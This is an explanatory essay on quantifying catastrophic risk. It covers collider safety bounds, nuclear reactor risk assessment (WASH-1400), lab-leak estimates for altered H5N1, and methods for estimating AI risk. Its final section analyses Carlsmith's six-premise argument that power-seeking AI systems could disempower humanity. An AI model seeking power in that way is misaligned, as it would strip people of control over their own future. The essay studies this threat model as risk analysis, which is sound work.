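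Kent asked Hans Bethe about this in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the analysis ruled out any meaningful probability.

The story may still be evidence of Compton's values. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with the human race. Kent infers that Compton probably did consider three in a million about the highest risk he could accept. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, which might have seemed tolerable in a war that had killed tens of millions.

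The figure has changed in the retelling. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Max Tegmark and three of his students, calls the story apocryphal and gives the limit as three in 100,000. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it*, an archived news report about the same work, gives one in three million, a ninetieth of the paper's figure.

### Expected deaths from a collider

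Kent calculated expected deaths by multiplying the published bounds on the probability of catastrophe at RHIC by a world population of 6 billion. Dar and colleagues' main bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound he took from the official RHIC review, about 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000. He was sure that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guessed that most people would set the limit below about ten.

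Comparing a small chance of killing everyone with killing fewer people for certain relies on risk aversion. People buy insurance that costs more than their average loss because they prefer a small, certain loss to the risk of a large one. If society should be at least that careful with lives, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. Kent therefore argued that the risk would be negligible only if it was far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the probability at which one death is expected on average.

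The physicists had used much more relaxed language. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. Their bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade, which adds up to 1 over 50 million decades, so it allows a high chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth at some point in that period. The first version of the RHIC review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". A later version dropped that phrase after Kent complained.

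Kent argues, rightly it seems, that the bounds were not reassuring on their own, so the case for safety also had to rest on the theoretical arguments. He doesn't claim that RHIC was dangerous, because the figure of 120 comes from an upper bound.

He then compared colliders with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators of a disposal site to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed below 10⁻⁵, and to keep looking for improvements until it was below 10⁻⁶. Kent took this to mean that a yearly risk above 10⁻⁶ of killing about five people is unacceptable. Scaling up from five deaths to 6 billion gives

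10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The limit is much stricter if future lives count. If about 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁷ people are still to come. Giving them all equal weight lowers Kent's limit to 10⁻²² a year.

### The inequality for the Large Hadron Collider

Kent's limits apply to the true risk, so they have to cover the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues put the two problems together for the LHC. Let *l* be the largest number of expected deaths we would accept from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected deaths are at least 6.5 × 10⁹ × *P*(*X*), and *P*(*X*) can't be smaller than the part that comes from argument failure. So we need

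*P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*) ≤ *l* / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*.

Suppose we accept 1,000 expected deaths, which is generous. The chance of a serious error in the safety report, multiplied by the chance of disaster given such an error, must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only 1 in 10,000 reports of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. They said the safety report should not be the last word on the LHC's safety, but did not say that the LHC was dangerous.

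A physicist might well be able to supply that argument. If the report's evidence from stars were wrong, the LHC would still be harmless unless gravity had an unusual form, black holes failed to evaporate, and one stayed inside the Earth and grew quickly. Multiplying those chances could easily give less than 0.15%. Satisfying someone who accepted only ten expected deaths would be much harder, because the figure would have to be below 1 in 65,000. The LHC's years of safe operation since then are almost no evidence about risks so small.

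With Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below one in 100 billion. It is hard to see how anyone could show that for an experiment with a plausible route to disaster. Kent answers the complaint that his standards are impossibly utopian by saying that more research could have lowered the RHIC bounds considerably. But that research would mostly have reduced *P*(*X*|*A*). More calculation cannot bring the chance of human error down to the same level, so a limit as strict as 10⁻¹⁵ would in practice ban any experiment for which someone had found a credible route to extinction.

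### Benefits and comparisons with other risks

The discussion so far covers only the possible harms. Nobody should take even a tiny risk for no benefit, but people reasonably take larger risks for a good reason. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing you and your family. Almost everyone would refuse, but some might accept if they were rushing a dying child to hospital.

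Kent accepts that basic physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves a huge number of lives, and that the chance of this needn't be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But an unforeseen discovery could also do enormous harm, so these possibilities partly cancel. He adds that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible, and the RHIC physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible.

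The case for accepting a risk from research is stronger when the research also reduces other risks of the same kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccine research adds one in a billion to the yearly chance of extinction but cuts the yearly chance from natural pandemics from 20 to 10 in a billion. Stopping the research would then make extinction more likely. However, the researchers' estimate of the benefit can also be wrong, so it deserves as much suspicion as their estimate of the danger.

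This differs from what Kent calls the asteroid test, which people at CERN and RHIC's home laboratory discussed. An asteroid big enough to cause mass extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the possibility that humans would survive, the test counts an artificial risk as acceptable if it is below about one in a billion a year. Dar and colleagues' main bound works out at two in a billion a year, so it would come close to passing. Kent objects that an industry couldn't justify killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. We may also be able to deflect asteroids. Kent's objection is a good one, because a collider does nothing to protect anyone from an asteroid.

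The limits differ enormously, as the expected deaths among 6.5 billion people show:

| Basis for the limit | Largest tolerable chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's alleged figure | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the first tests | about 20,000 |
| Ord and colleagues' LHC example | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in total | 1,000 |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ per year | 6 or 7 per year |
| Kent, one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total | 1 |
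| Kent, from radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | under 0.00001 per year |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² per year | under 10⁻¹² per year |

### Future lives and minute probabilities

The strictest limit in the table depends on counting people who would never be born as losses. Kent finds some support for this in the radiation guidelines, which give future people at least as much protection as people alive now. But the guidelines concern people who will exist and might get ill. Someone can believe that we mustn't poison our descendants without believing that having no descendants would harm anyone. Kent acknowledges that it is unclear who bears the loss, and that nobody knows whether most people share his view.

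Some people doubt the practice of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and was one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk bound by the world's population. In a related philosophical problem called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If you decide by expected value alone, you should hand it over whenever the promised reward is large enough to outweigh your disbelief. The same reasoning would let anyone stop any experiment by describing a terrible enough outcome.

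Ignoring every probability below some cut-off is a poor solution because small risks add up. With a cut-off of one in a billion, a thousand experiments that each carried a risk of one in 2 billion would all pass, although together they would have a one in 2 million chance of killing everyone. A better solution is to require some evidence for the proposed route to catastrophe before multiplying its probability by the harm. This is enough to dismiss the mugger's threat, but it leaves hard cases such as strangelets, where the route is consistent with known physical laws but almost certainly isn't real.

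The problem doesn't arise for every field. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects Pascal's mugging as an objection to worrying about AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are very far from tiny. Possible flaws in the arguments behind those estimates also matter less for this reason. A flaw could lower a 10% estimate as easily as raise it, and people who think the true figure is 1% still have to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

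### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Some industries already use numerical limits on risk, such as the British limits for radioactive waste. Those limits cover the yearly risk to an individual, so applying them unchanged to extinction would be a mistake. If 500 people near a waste site each face a one-in-a-million risk of death every year, we should expect one death every 2,000 years. The same risk to all 8 billion people would mean an expected 8,000 deaths a year.

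Industries that could cause disasters don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) report in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand a major break in a coolant pipe, and an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely those events are. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilities as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms from AI would be so severe that their probability must be zero. They call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe, though they concede that nobody can yet provide such a proof for current systems. A proof would be valuable, but it could give a probability of zero only if its assumptions were right.

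Most of the numbers proposed for AI in 2025 are illustrations. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to state the probability and severity of harm they will tolerate. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, suggest that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For harms whose error bars they consider too large for numbers, they recommend detailed scenarios. None of these figures is a limit on the chance of extinction. Caputo and colleagues also point out that choosing limits is a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies.

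The companies have mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. These thresholds are easier to test than a probability of harm, but the public can't learn from them how much risk remains once the precautions are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company had ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

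Experts don't agree on what the companies should do instead. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 of them in late 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Most thought that anyone who sets a threshold should have to justify it, but they didn't agree on how. They also generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking, and that a company might underestimate its own risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

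## How is the chance of a reactor or laboratory accident calculated?

In the early 1970s about 50 commercial nuclear reactors were running or nearly ready to run in the United States, and none had released much radioactivity, so engineers couldn't estimate the chance of a serious accident by counting past ones. But pumps, valves and operators fail often enough for engineers to estimate the probability of those failures from past cases. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into a sequence of such failures and combines their probabilities to estimate the chance of the whole accident, even if it has never happened.

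Earlier work had mostly estimated the damage an accident could do, without calculating how likely one was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a bad accident could kill 3,400 people and cost $7 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but the Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

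In 1972 the commission gave the problem to a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), this was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, the two kinds of diagram on which the method depends.

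### From a burst pipe to a death toll

Reactor fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel melts, and Rasmussen's team thought that only melting could release a large amount of radioactivity. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each happens.
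2. Draw an event tree forward from each one. The tree branches at every safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works or fails, and each path through the branches is a different accident.
3. Draw a fault tree backward from the failure of each safeguard to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If any one fault is enough, the probabilities add up (almost exactly, when they are small). If several independent faults have to happen together, they multiply.
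4. Multiply along each path to get the frequency of that accident, then add up the paths that end in melted fuel.
5. Estimate the consequences. Rasmussen's team did this for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years and has two emergency pumps. In 1,000 demands, each pump fails to start five times, has a stuck valve four times and has no electricity once. The fault tree adds these up to 10 failures in 1,000, or 1 in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the fuel melts with a frequency of

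0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per year,

or once in 100,000 years. But suppose both pumps get their electricity from the same supply. A tenth of each pump's failures now disable the other pump too, and the frequency becomes

0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year,

which is eleven times higher. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness disables several safeguards at once. A third pump on the same supply would hardly help, because the answer would still be about 10⁻⁴. With fully independent pumps, it would have fallen to 10⁻⁷.

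Small frequencies like these are easy to misread. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives an illustrative total accident frequency of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident about every 26,000 years for a single reactor. With 400 such reactors in the world, we should expect an accident about every 66 years.

### The estimates in WASH-1400

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. They expected most melts to kill nobody. They put the chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. The worst accident they reported would kill 3,300 people and had a probability of about 1 in a billion. They thought their probabilities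 could be about five times too high or too low.

NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. Charts in the executive summary of WASH-1400 compare reactors with other dangers and show that 100 reactors are about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. The charts include only deaths soon after an accident. The same summary estimates that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which adds up to thousands. These cancers are few compared with the 17,000 a year expected anyway among the people exposed, but they are a large part of the accident's harm, and the charts leave them out.

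### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which included both critics and defenders of the study. In Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the group called the method sound but couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

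Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would fail together. They assumed that one rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred also disables the other rods, it is 10⁻⁶. The team's estimate was 10⁻⁹, the square root of the product of these two figures. An ordinary average would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher, and there was no engineering reason to prefer either kind of average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

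They preferred an estimate based on experience. NRC staff knew of one reactor whose shutdown system had turned out during a test not to work, in 659 reactor-years of operation. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks, or 1/26 of a year. The chance that the system is out of order when someone needs it is then

1/659 × 1/26 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵,

which is four or five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

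WASH-1400 did not present fire as an important way for an accident to start. In March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a worker's candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the plant had broken the rules on keeping their cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only water still reaching the reactor came from a pump meant for another purpose. The operators repaired the valves in time.

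An appendix to WASH-1400 put the chance that the fire would have melted the core at about 1 in 300. The team treated the failure of the last four valves as random, which implied a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner than they did. In fact, the valves failed because their shared air tank had run out. Lewis and colleagues compared them to a car that goes 250 miles on a tank of petrol. The same statistical model would give the car a fair chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

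But some errors made the estimated risk too high. In most of its calculations, the team had given people little credit for improvising, which is how the operators at Browns Ferry saved the reactor. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, argued that the figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty had been understated.

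In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and admitted that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the NRC as saying it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

### How the estimates compare with real accidents

Two months later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, and the WASH-1400 figure implied about a 2% chance of a core melt in that time. One accident isn't enough to tell whether the country had been unlucky or the figure was too low.

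Five large power reactors have melted since WASH-1400 was published, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so on the WASH-1400 figure we would expect one melt. The actual rate is one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is at the edge of the factor of five that the team allowed.

The comparison is rough. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. The Fukushima reactors melted because one tsunami knocked out power to all of them, so it is fairer to count one accident there than three. That leaves two accidents where the WASH-1400 figure predicts about one, and the difference could easily be chance. The record therefore doesn't show that the estimate was wildly optimistic, but it doesn't support the claim that the estimate was too pessimistic.

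In 1989 the NRC published a draft update of WASH-1400 for five American plants. The final version estimated the chance of a melt caused by a fault inside the plant, and its average estimates ran from about 4 in a million per year at the best plant to about 3 in 10,000 at the worst. The American record of one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, or 2 in 10,000 per year, falls inside that range. But plants made safety changes after that melt, so the record is a poor test of estimates for the plants as they are now.

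### Why engineers kept the method

A PRA can be useful even if its total is wrong by a factor of ten, because many of the errors affect every path and may not change how the paths rank. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the chance of a melt in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which is supposed to let water flow in only one direction. By the time of the Lewis review, operators had dealt with the problem in the reactors that had it, which was worth doing whether the chance of a melt was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

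The team had also concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance. A relief valve then stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. I think this is the best argument for the method, because the team had identified the right kind of accident even though its estimate of the total risk was still disputed.

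The ranking can still mislead if the list of paths is flawed, or if the neglected common causes affect some paths much more than others. That is a good reason for the NRC to combine calculated probabilities with engineering judgement, and for regulators to keep fixed rules like those that Touzet and colleagues describe. If a plant obeys a rule that backup cables must run through separate spaces, the rule protects the reactor even if nobody has estimated the chance of a fire correctly. Lewis and colleagues similarly thought that the main protection against common causes had to come from dealing directly with the fires, floods, earthquakes and other events that start them, because nobody could show that the trees included every consequence.

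### The same calculation for a laboratory virus

In a laboratory, the initiating event is a worker's infection, the safeguards are whatever stops it from spreading, and the consequence is the number of deaths. This calculation became controversial after 2011, when two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the teams.

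In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, used records from American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, to estimate the chance of infection. Those laboratories had reported four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. A second set of records, from one US research institute, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

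For the chance that one infection would start a pandemic, Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range of 5% to 60%. It isn't 100% because a chain of infection can die out by luck. In one simple model, where each patient infects two others on average but the number varies a lot, half of all chains starting from a single person die out. Multiplying the two steps gives

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.001,

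or a chance of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic. Allowing for how many people might catch the virus and how many of those might die, they arrived at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The upper figure corresponds to a pandemic that kills 1.4 billion people, which would be a global catastrophe but not extinction.

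Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that records from other laboratories, working with other microbes, were of little use for judging the risk in his own, where specially trained staff used sealed cabinets and had vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine available. He estimated that an accidental infection followed by further spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

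The two estimates differ by a factor of millions because they use different figures for the chance that a worker is infected and the chance that the infection then gets past the remaining precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their figures on what had happened in many laboratories. Fouchier started from a lower rate of infection and reduced it further for each of his laboratory's precautions. The disagreement over how deadly the virus would be doesn't contribute to the gap, because Fouchier's 33 billion years refers to infection and spread rather than deaths.

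Some invented numbers show how quickly such reductions add up. Start with a 0.2% chance of infection and add six precautions, each of which fails 1 time in 20. If they fail independently, the result is

0.002 × (1/20)⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about once in 32 billion years. Now suppose that in 1 case out of 1,000 a single mistake defeats all six. The chance rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 60,000 times higher.

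Mistakes of this kind have happened. In early 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory. The staff there found out only after their chickens died, so anyone exposed before then would not have known to quarantine.

Fouchier was right that an average can be badly wrong for one well-run laboratory, and the American infections were with bacteria and a fungus rather than flu. His laboratory may well have been ten or a hundred times safer than average. But a figure like one in 33 billion is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it, so it can't be the overall probability of an accident. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has a firmer basis, though it relies on only four infections, and by luck there could have been two or eight. Their upper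 figure also combines the most pessimistic values from several steps.

### Better data, and how much is missing

The US National Institutes of Health commissioned a much longer study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016). Gryphon mostly compared the danger of an altered virus with that of the natural strains laboratories already handle, rather than estimating absolute probabilities, because uncertainty about the accident rate largely cancels out in such a comparison. It found that only some alterations would add much to the risk of a pandemic. It also found so little data on human error in biological laboratories that it had to borrow error rates from other industries, much as Rasmussen's team had borrowed failure rates from outside nuclear power.

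Gryphon described the benefits the experiments could bring, such as vaccine strains that grow faster, and whether safer methods could provide the same benefits. It didn't estimate how many lives these benefits would save, so nobody could calculate whether they outweighed the risks. A government also can't judge from a relative figure whether the risk is acceptable. Studying a virus ten times as dangerous as a natural strain might or might not be very safe, depending on the accident rate, which Gryphon couldn't supply.

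The broadest recent count is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2024). They found published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. About half of the infections were with one type of *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, so we can learn little from the total about laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

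The real number must be higher, because most countries don't require laboratories to publish infections, and a worker with a mild fever may never learn where it came from. If laboratories report only one infection in ten, the true number is ten times the recorded one. The count also can't be turned into a rate per hour worked, because nobody knows the total hours worked in the world's laboratories. Canada has required licensed laboratories to report exposures since 2015, which makes its records more useful for estimating a rate, although staff still have to notice an exposure and admit to it.

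There is even less evidence on the chance of further spread. Laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in 2003 and 2004, after the main epidemic had ended. The infections in Singapore and Taipei did not spread, but the Beijing outbreak infected nine people, one of whom died, before health workers stopped it. These cases show that an escape can spread through a community, but they are far too few to tell whether the chance is nearer 5% or 60%. SARS was also easier to contain than flu, which usually spreads before people are ill enough to isolate.

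### Theft, misuse and failures nobody listed

The calculation for a laboratory covers only accidents. Multiplying the rates at which safeguards fail by accident doesn't give the chance of a deliberate release, because an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard. Accident rates also don't measure how common it is for someone with access to a pathogen to release it deliberately. The FBI concluded, for example, that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory whose job gave him access to the bacteria.

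Misuse of published results doesn't fit a calculation of risk per laboratory-year either, because a published method stays available after the laboratory closes. Gryphon assessed deliberate misuse separately from accidents, and the results don't combine into a single probability.

Failures that nobody has listed are a problem for both reactors and laboratories. Rasmussen's team said they could not prove they had included every accident, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Jackson and colleagues think the method fits AI poorly without major changes, partly because it requires failures to be listed in advance. Lewis and colleagues suggested a partial check for reactors. If important paths to an accident were missing from the analysis, minor incidents that matched none of the known paths should start to appear as operating experience grew. They knew of only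 one possible example, the Browns Ferry fire, but some of them still had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

The check works only if people report their minor incidents. Reactor operators must report many of theirs to the NRC, but many laboratories have no outside body that collects near misses. If those laboratories' records show no surprises, that is therefore only weak evidence that the list of failures is complete.

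## What can be estimated when there is no precedent and no accident record?

Engineers can count how often a valve sticks, and laboratories have at least a partial record of infections. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems taking control from humanity, because it has never happened. People who estimate that danger must rely mostly on judgement, though they can make it more careful and easier for others to check.

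*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Nearly half of the sources, including all of those on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

### Ten ways to get a number

Beard and colleagues informally rated ten methods on how rigorous they are, how well they handle uncertainty, how useful the results are, and how easily a small research group could apply them. No method did well on all four.

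| Method | What it can deliver | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | A starting guess before any evidence | The answer depends heavily on the assumptions |
| Extrapolation and simple models | A quick estimate from smaller or commoner events | Assumes the future will resemble the record |
| Fault trees | A picture of which failures matter most | Handles linked failures badly |
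| Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked events) | Estimates that change as evidence arrives | Needs a great many probabilities |
| Adapted scientific models | Rigorous estimates, for instance of extreme climate change | Someone must already have built a good model |
| One person's opinion | An estimate of almost anything | Bias and overconfidence |
| Opinion surveys | An average that cancels some individual errors | Errors that everyone shares remain |
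| Weighted opinions | More influence for people with good records | Nobody has a record on extinction |
| Structured expert discussion | Reasons and ranges from several disciplines | Slow, and people may feel pressure to agree |
| Prediction markets | A running estimate, with rewards for accuracy | Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction |

The best-known philosophical argument, the doomsday argument, is that we are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live, so humanity probably doesn't have an enormously long future. One version gives a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20% chance within the next century.

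Beard and colleagues thought researchers should make much more use of structured discussion, especially for AI. One method is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again. Careful questioning can help too. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and what such a disease would have to be like, and most gave usable answers. One still thought it impossible, but could now give a reason, which was that public health services would always stop it in time.

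The methods that scored best overall were also hard to use. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls this a general trade-off between quality and ease. He adds that an estimate is worth having only if it could change a decision, since a precaution with no drawbacks is a good idea whatever the size of the risk. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox accept the trade-off but reply that researchers could easily improve on both counts. For instance, a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty more reliably, but few people who publish estimates mention having had any.

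Baum's point about decisions is of limited help with AI. Some precautions have such small drawbacks that they are worth taking whatever the size of the risk, but delaying a powerful technology could mean losing large benefits, so whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how large the risk is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to make a judgement easier to check is decomposition, which means breaking a big question into smaller ones and combining the answers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the fear that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy and gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

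1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. The systems will also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
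4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He left the figures for the premises as they were, so a reader can't tell from the report which of them he had changed his mind about.

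Small changes in the premises' probabilities can greatly change their product. Lowering six premises from 80% to 60% each reduces the product from 26% to less than 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

The breakdown is more useful for finding where people disagree. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. He said most of the difference came from his being more optimistic about possible remedies. The similar totals are only weak confirmation, because both men used the same six premises.

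A breakdown also shows how to revise an estimate in response to news. If the first two premises came true, Carlsmith's other four figures would give a risk of about 10%. But if those premises came true much sooner than he expected, researchers would have had less time to learn how to control such systems, so his figure for the third premise should probably go up too.

### Does a long chain make the answer too low?

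Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. But people are bad at imagining that they already know those premises are true. Someone judging the fourth premise may forget to assume that companies already have strong reasons to use systems they can't reliably control. As an extreme example, suppose six premises each have a 60% chance of being true, and are either all true or all false. The chance that all six are true is then 60%, but anyone who treats them as independent will get less than 5%.

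People also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. Suppose an assessor thinks a step is 90% likely, then splits it into three parts and gives each part 90%. Multiplying these gives the step a probability of only 73%, although nothing about the world has changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

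Carlsmith tried to check for it by rewriting his argument with three premises, which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this isn't much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also notes that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to happen, which would make the estimate too high.

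In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's chain leads people to underestimate the risk because it asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This choice can change the estimate a lot. If six things must all go wrong and each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of catastrophe is 26%, but if six things must all go right and each has an 80% chance, it is 74%. An assessor who has time for only one extra check should probably build the chain both ways and see whether the answers are compatible.

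A chain of premises also leaves out every route to catastrophe in which one of the premises is false. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith posted for feedback, noticed that he treated the risk from his six premises as the whole risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith accepts in the final report that the product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't count catastrophes in which AI helps the wrong people gain power, because those are outside his question.

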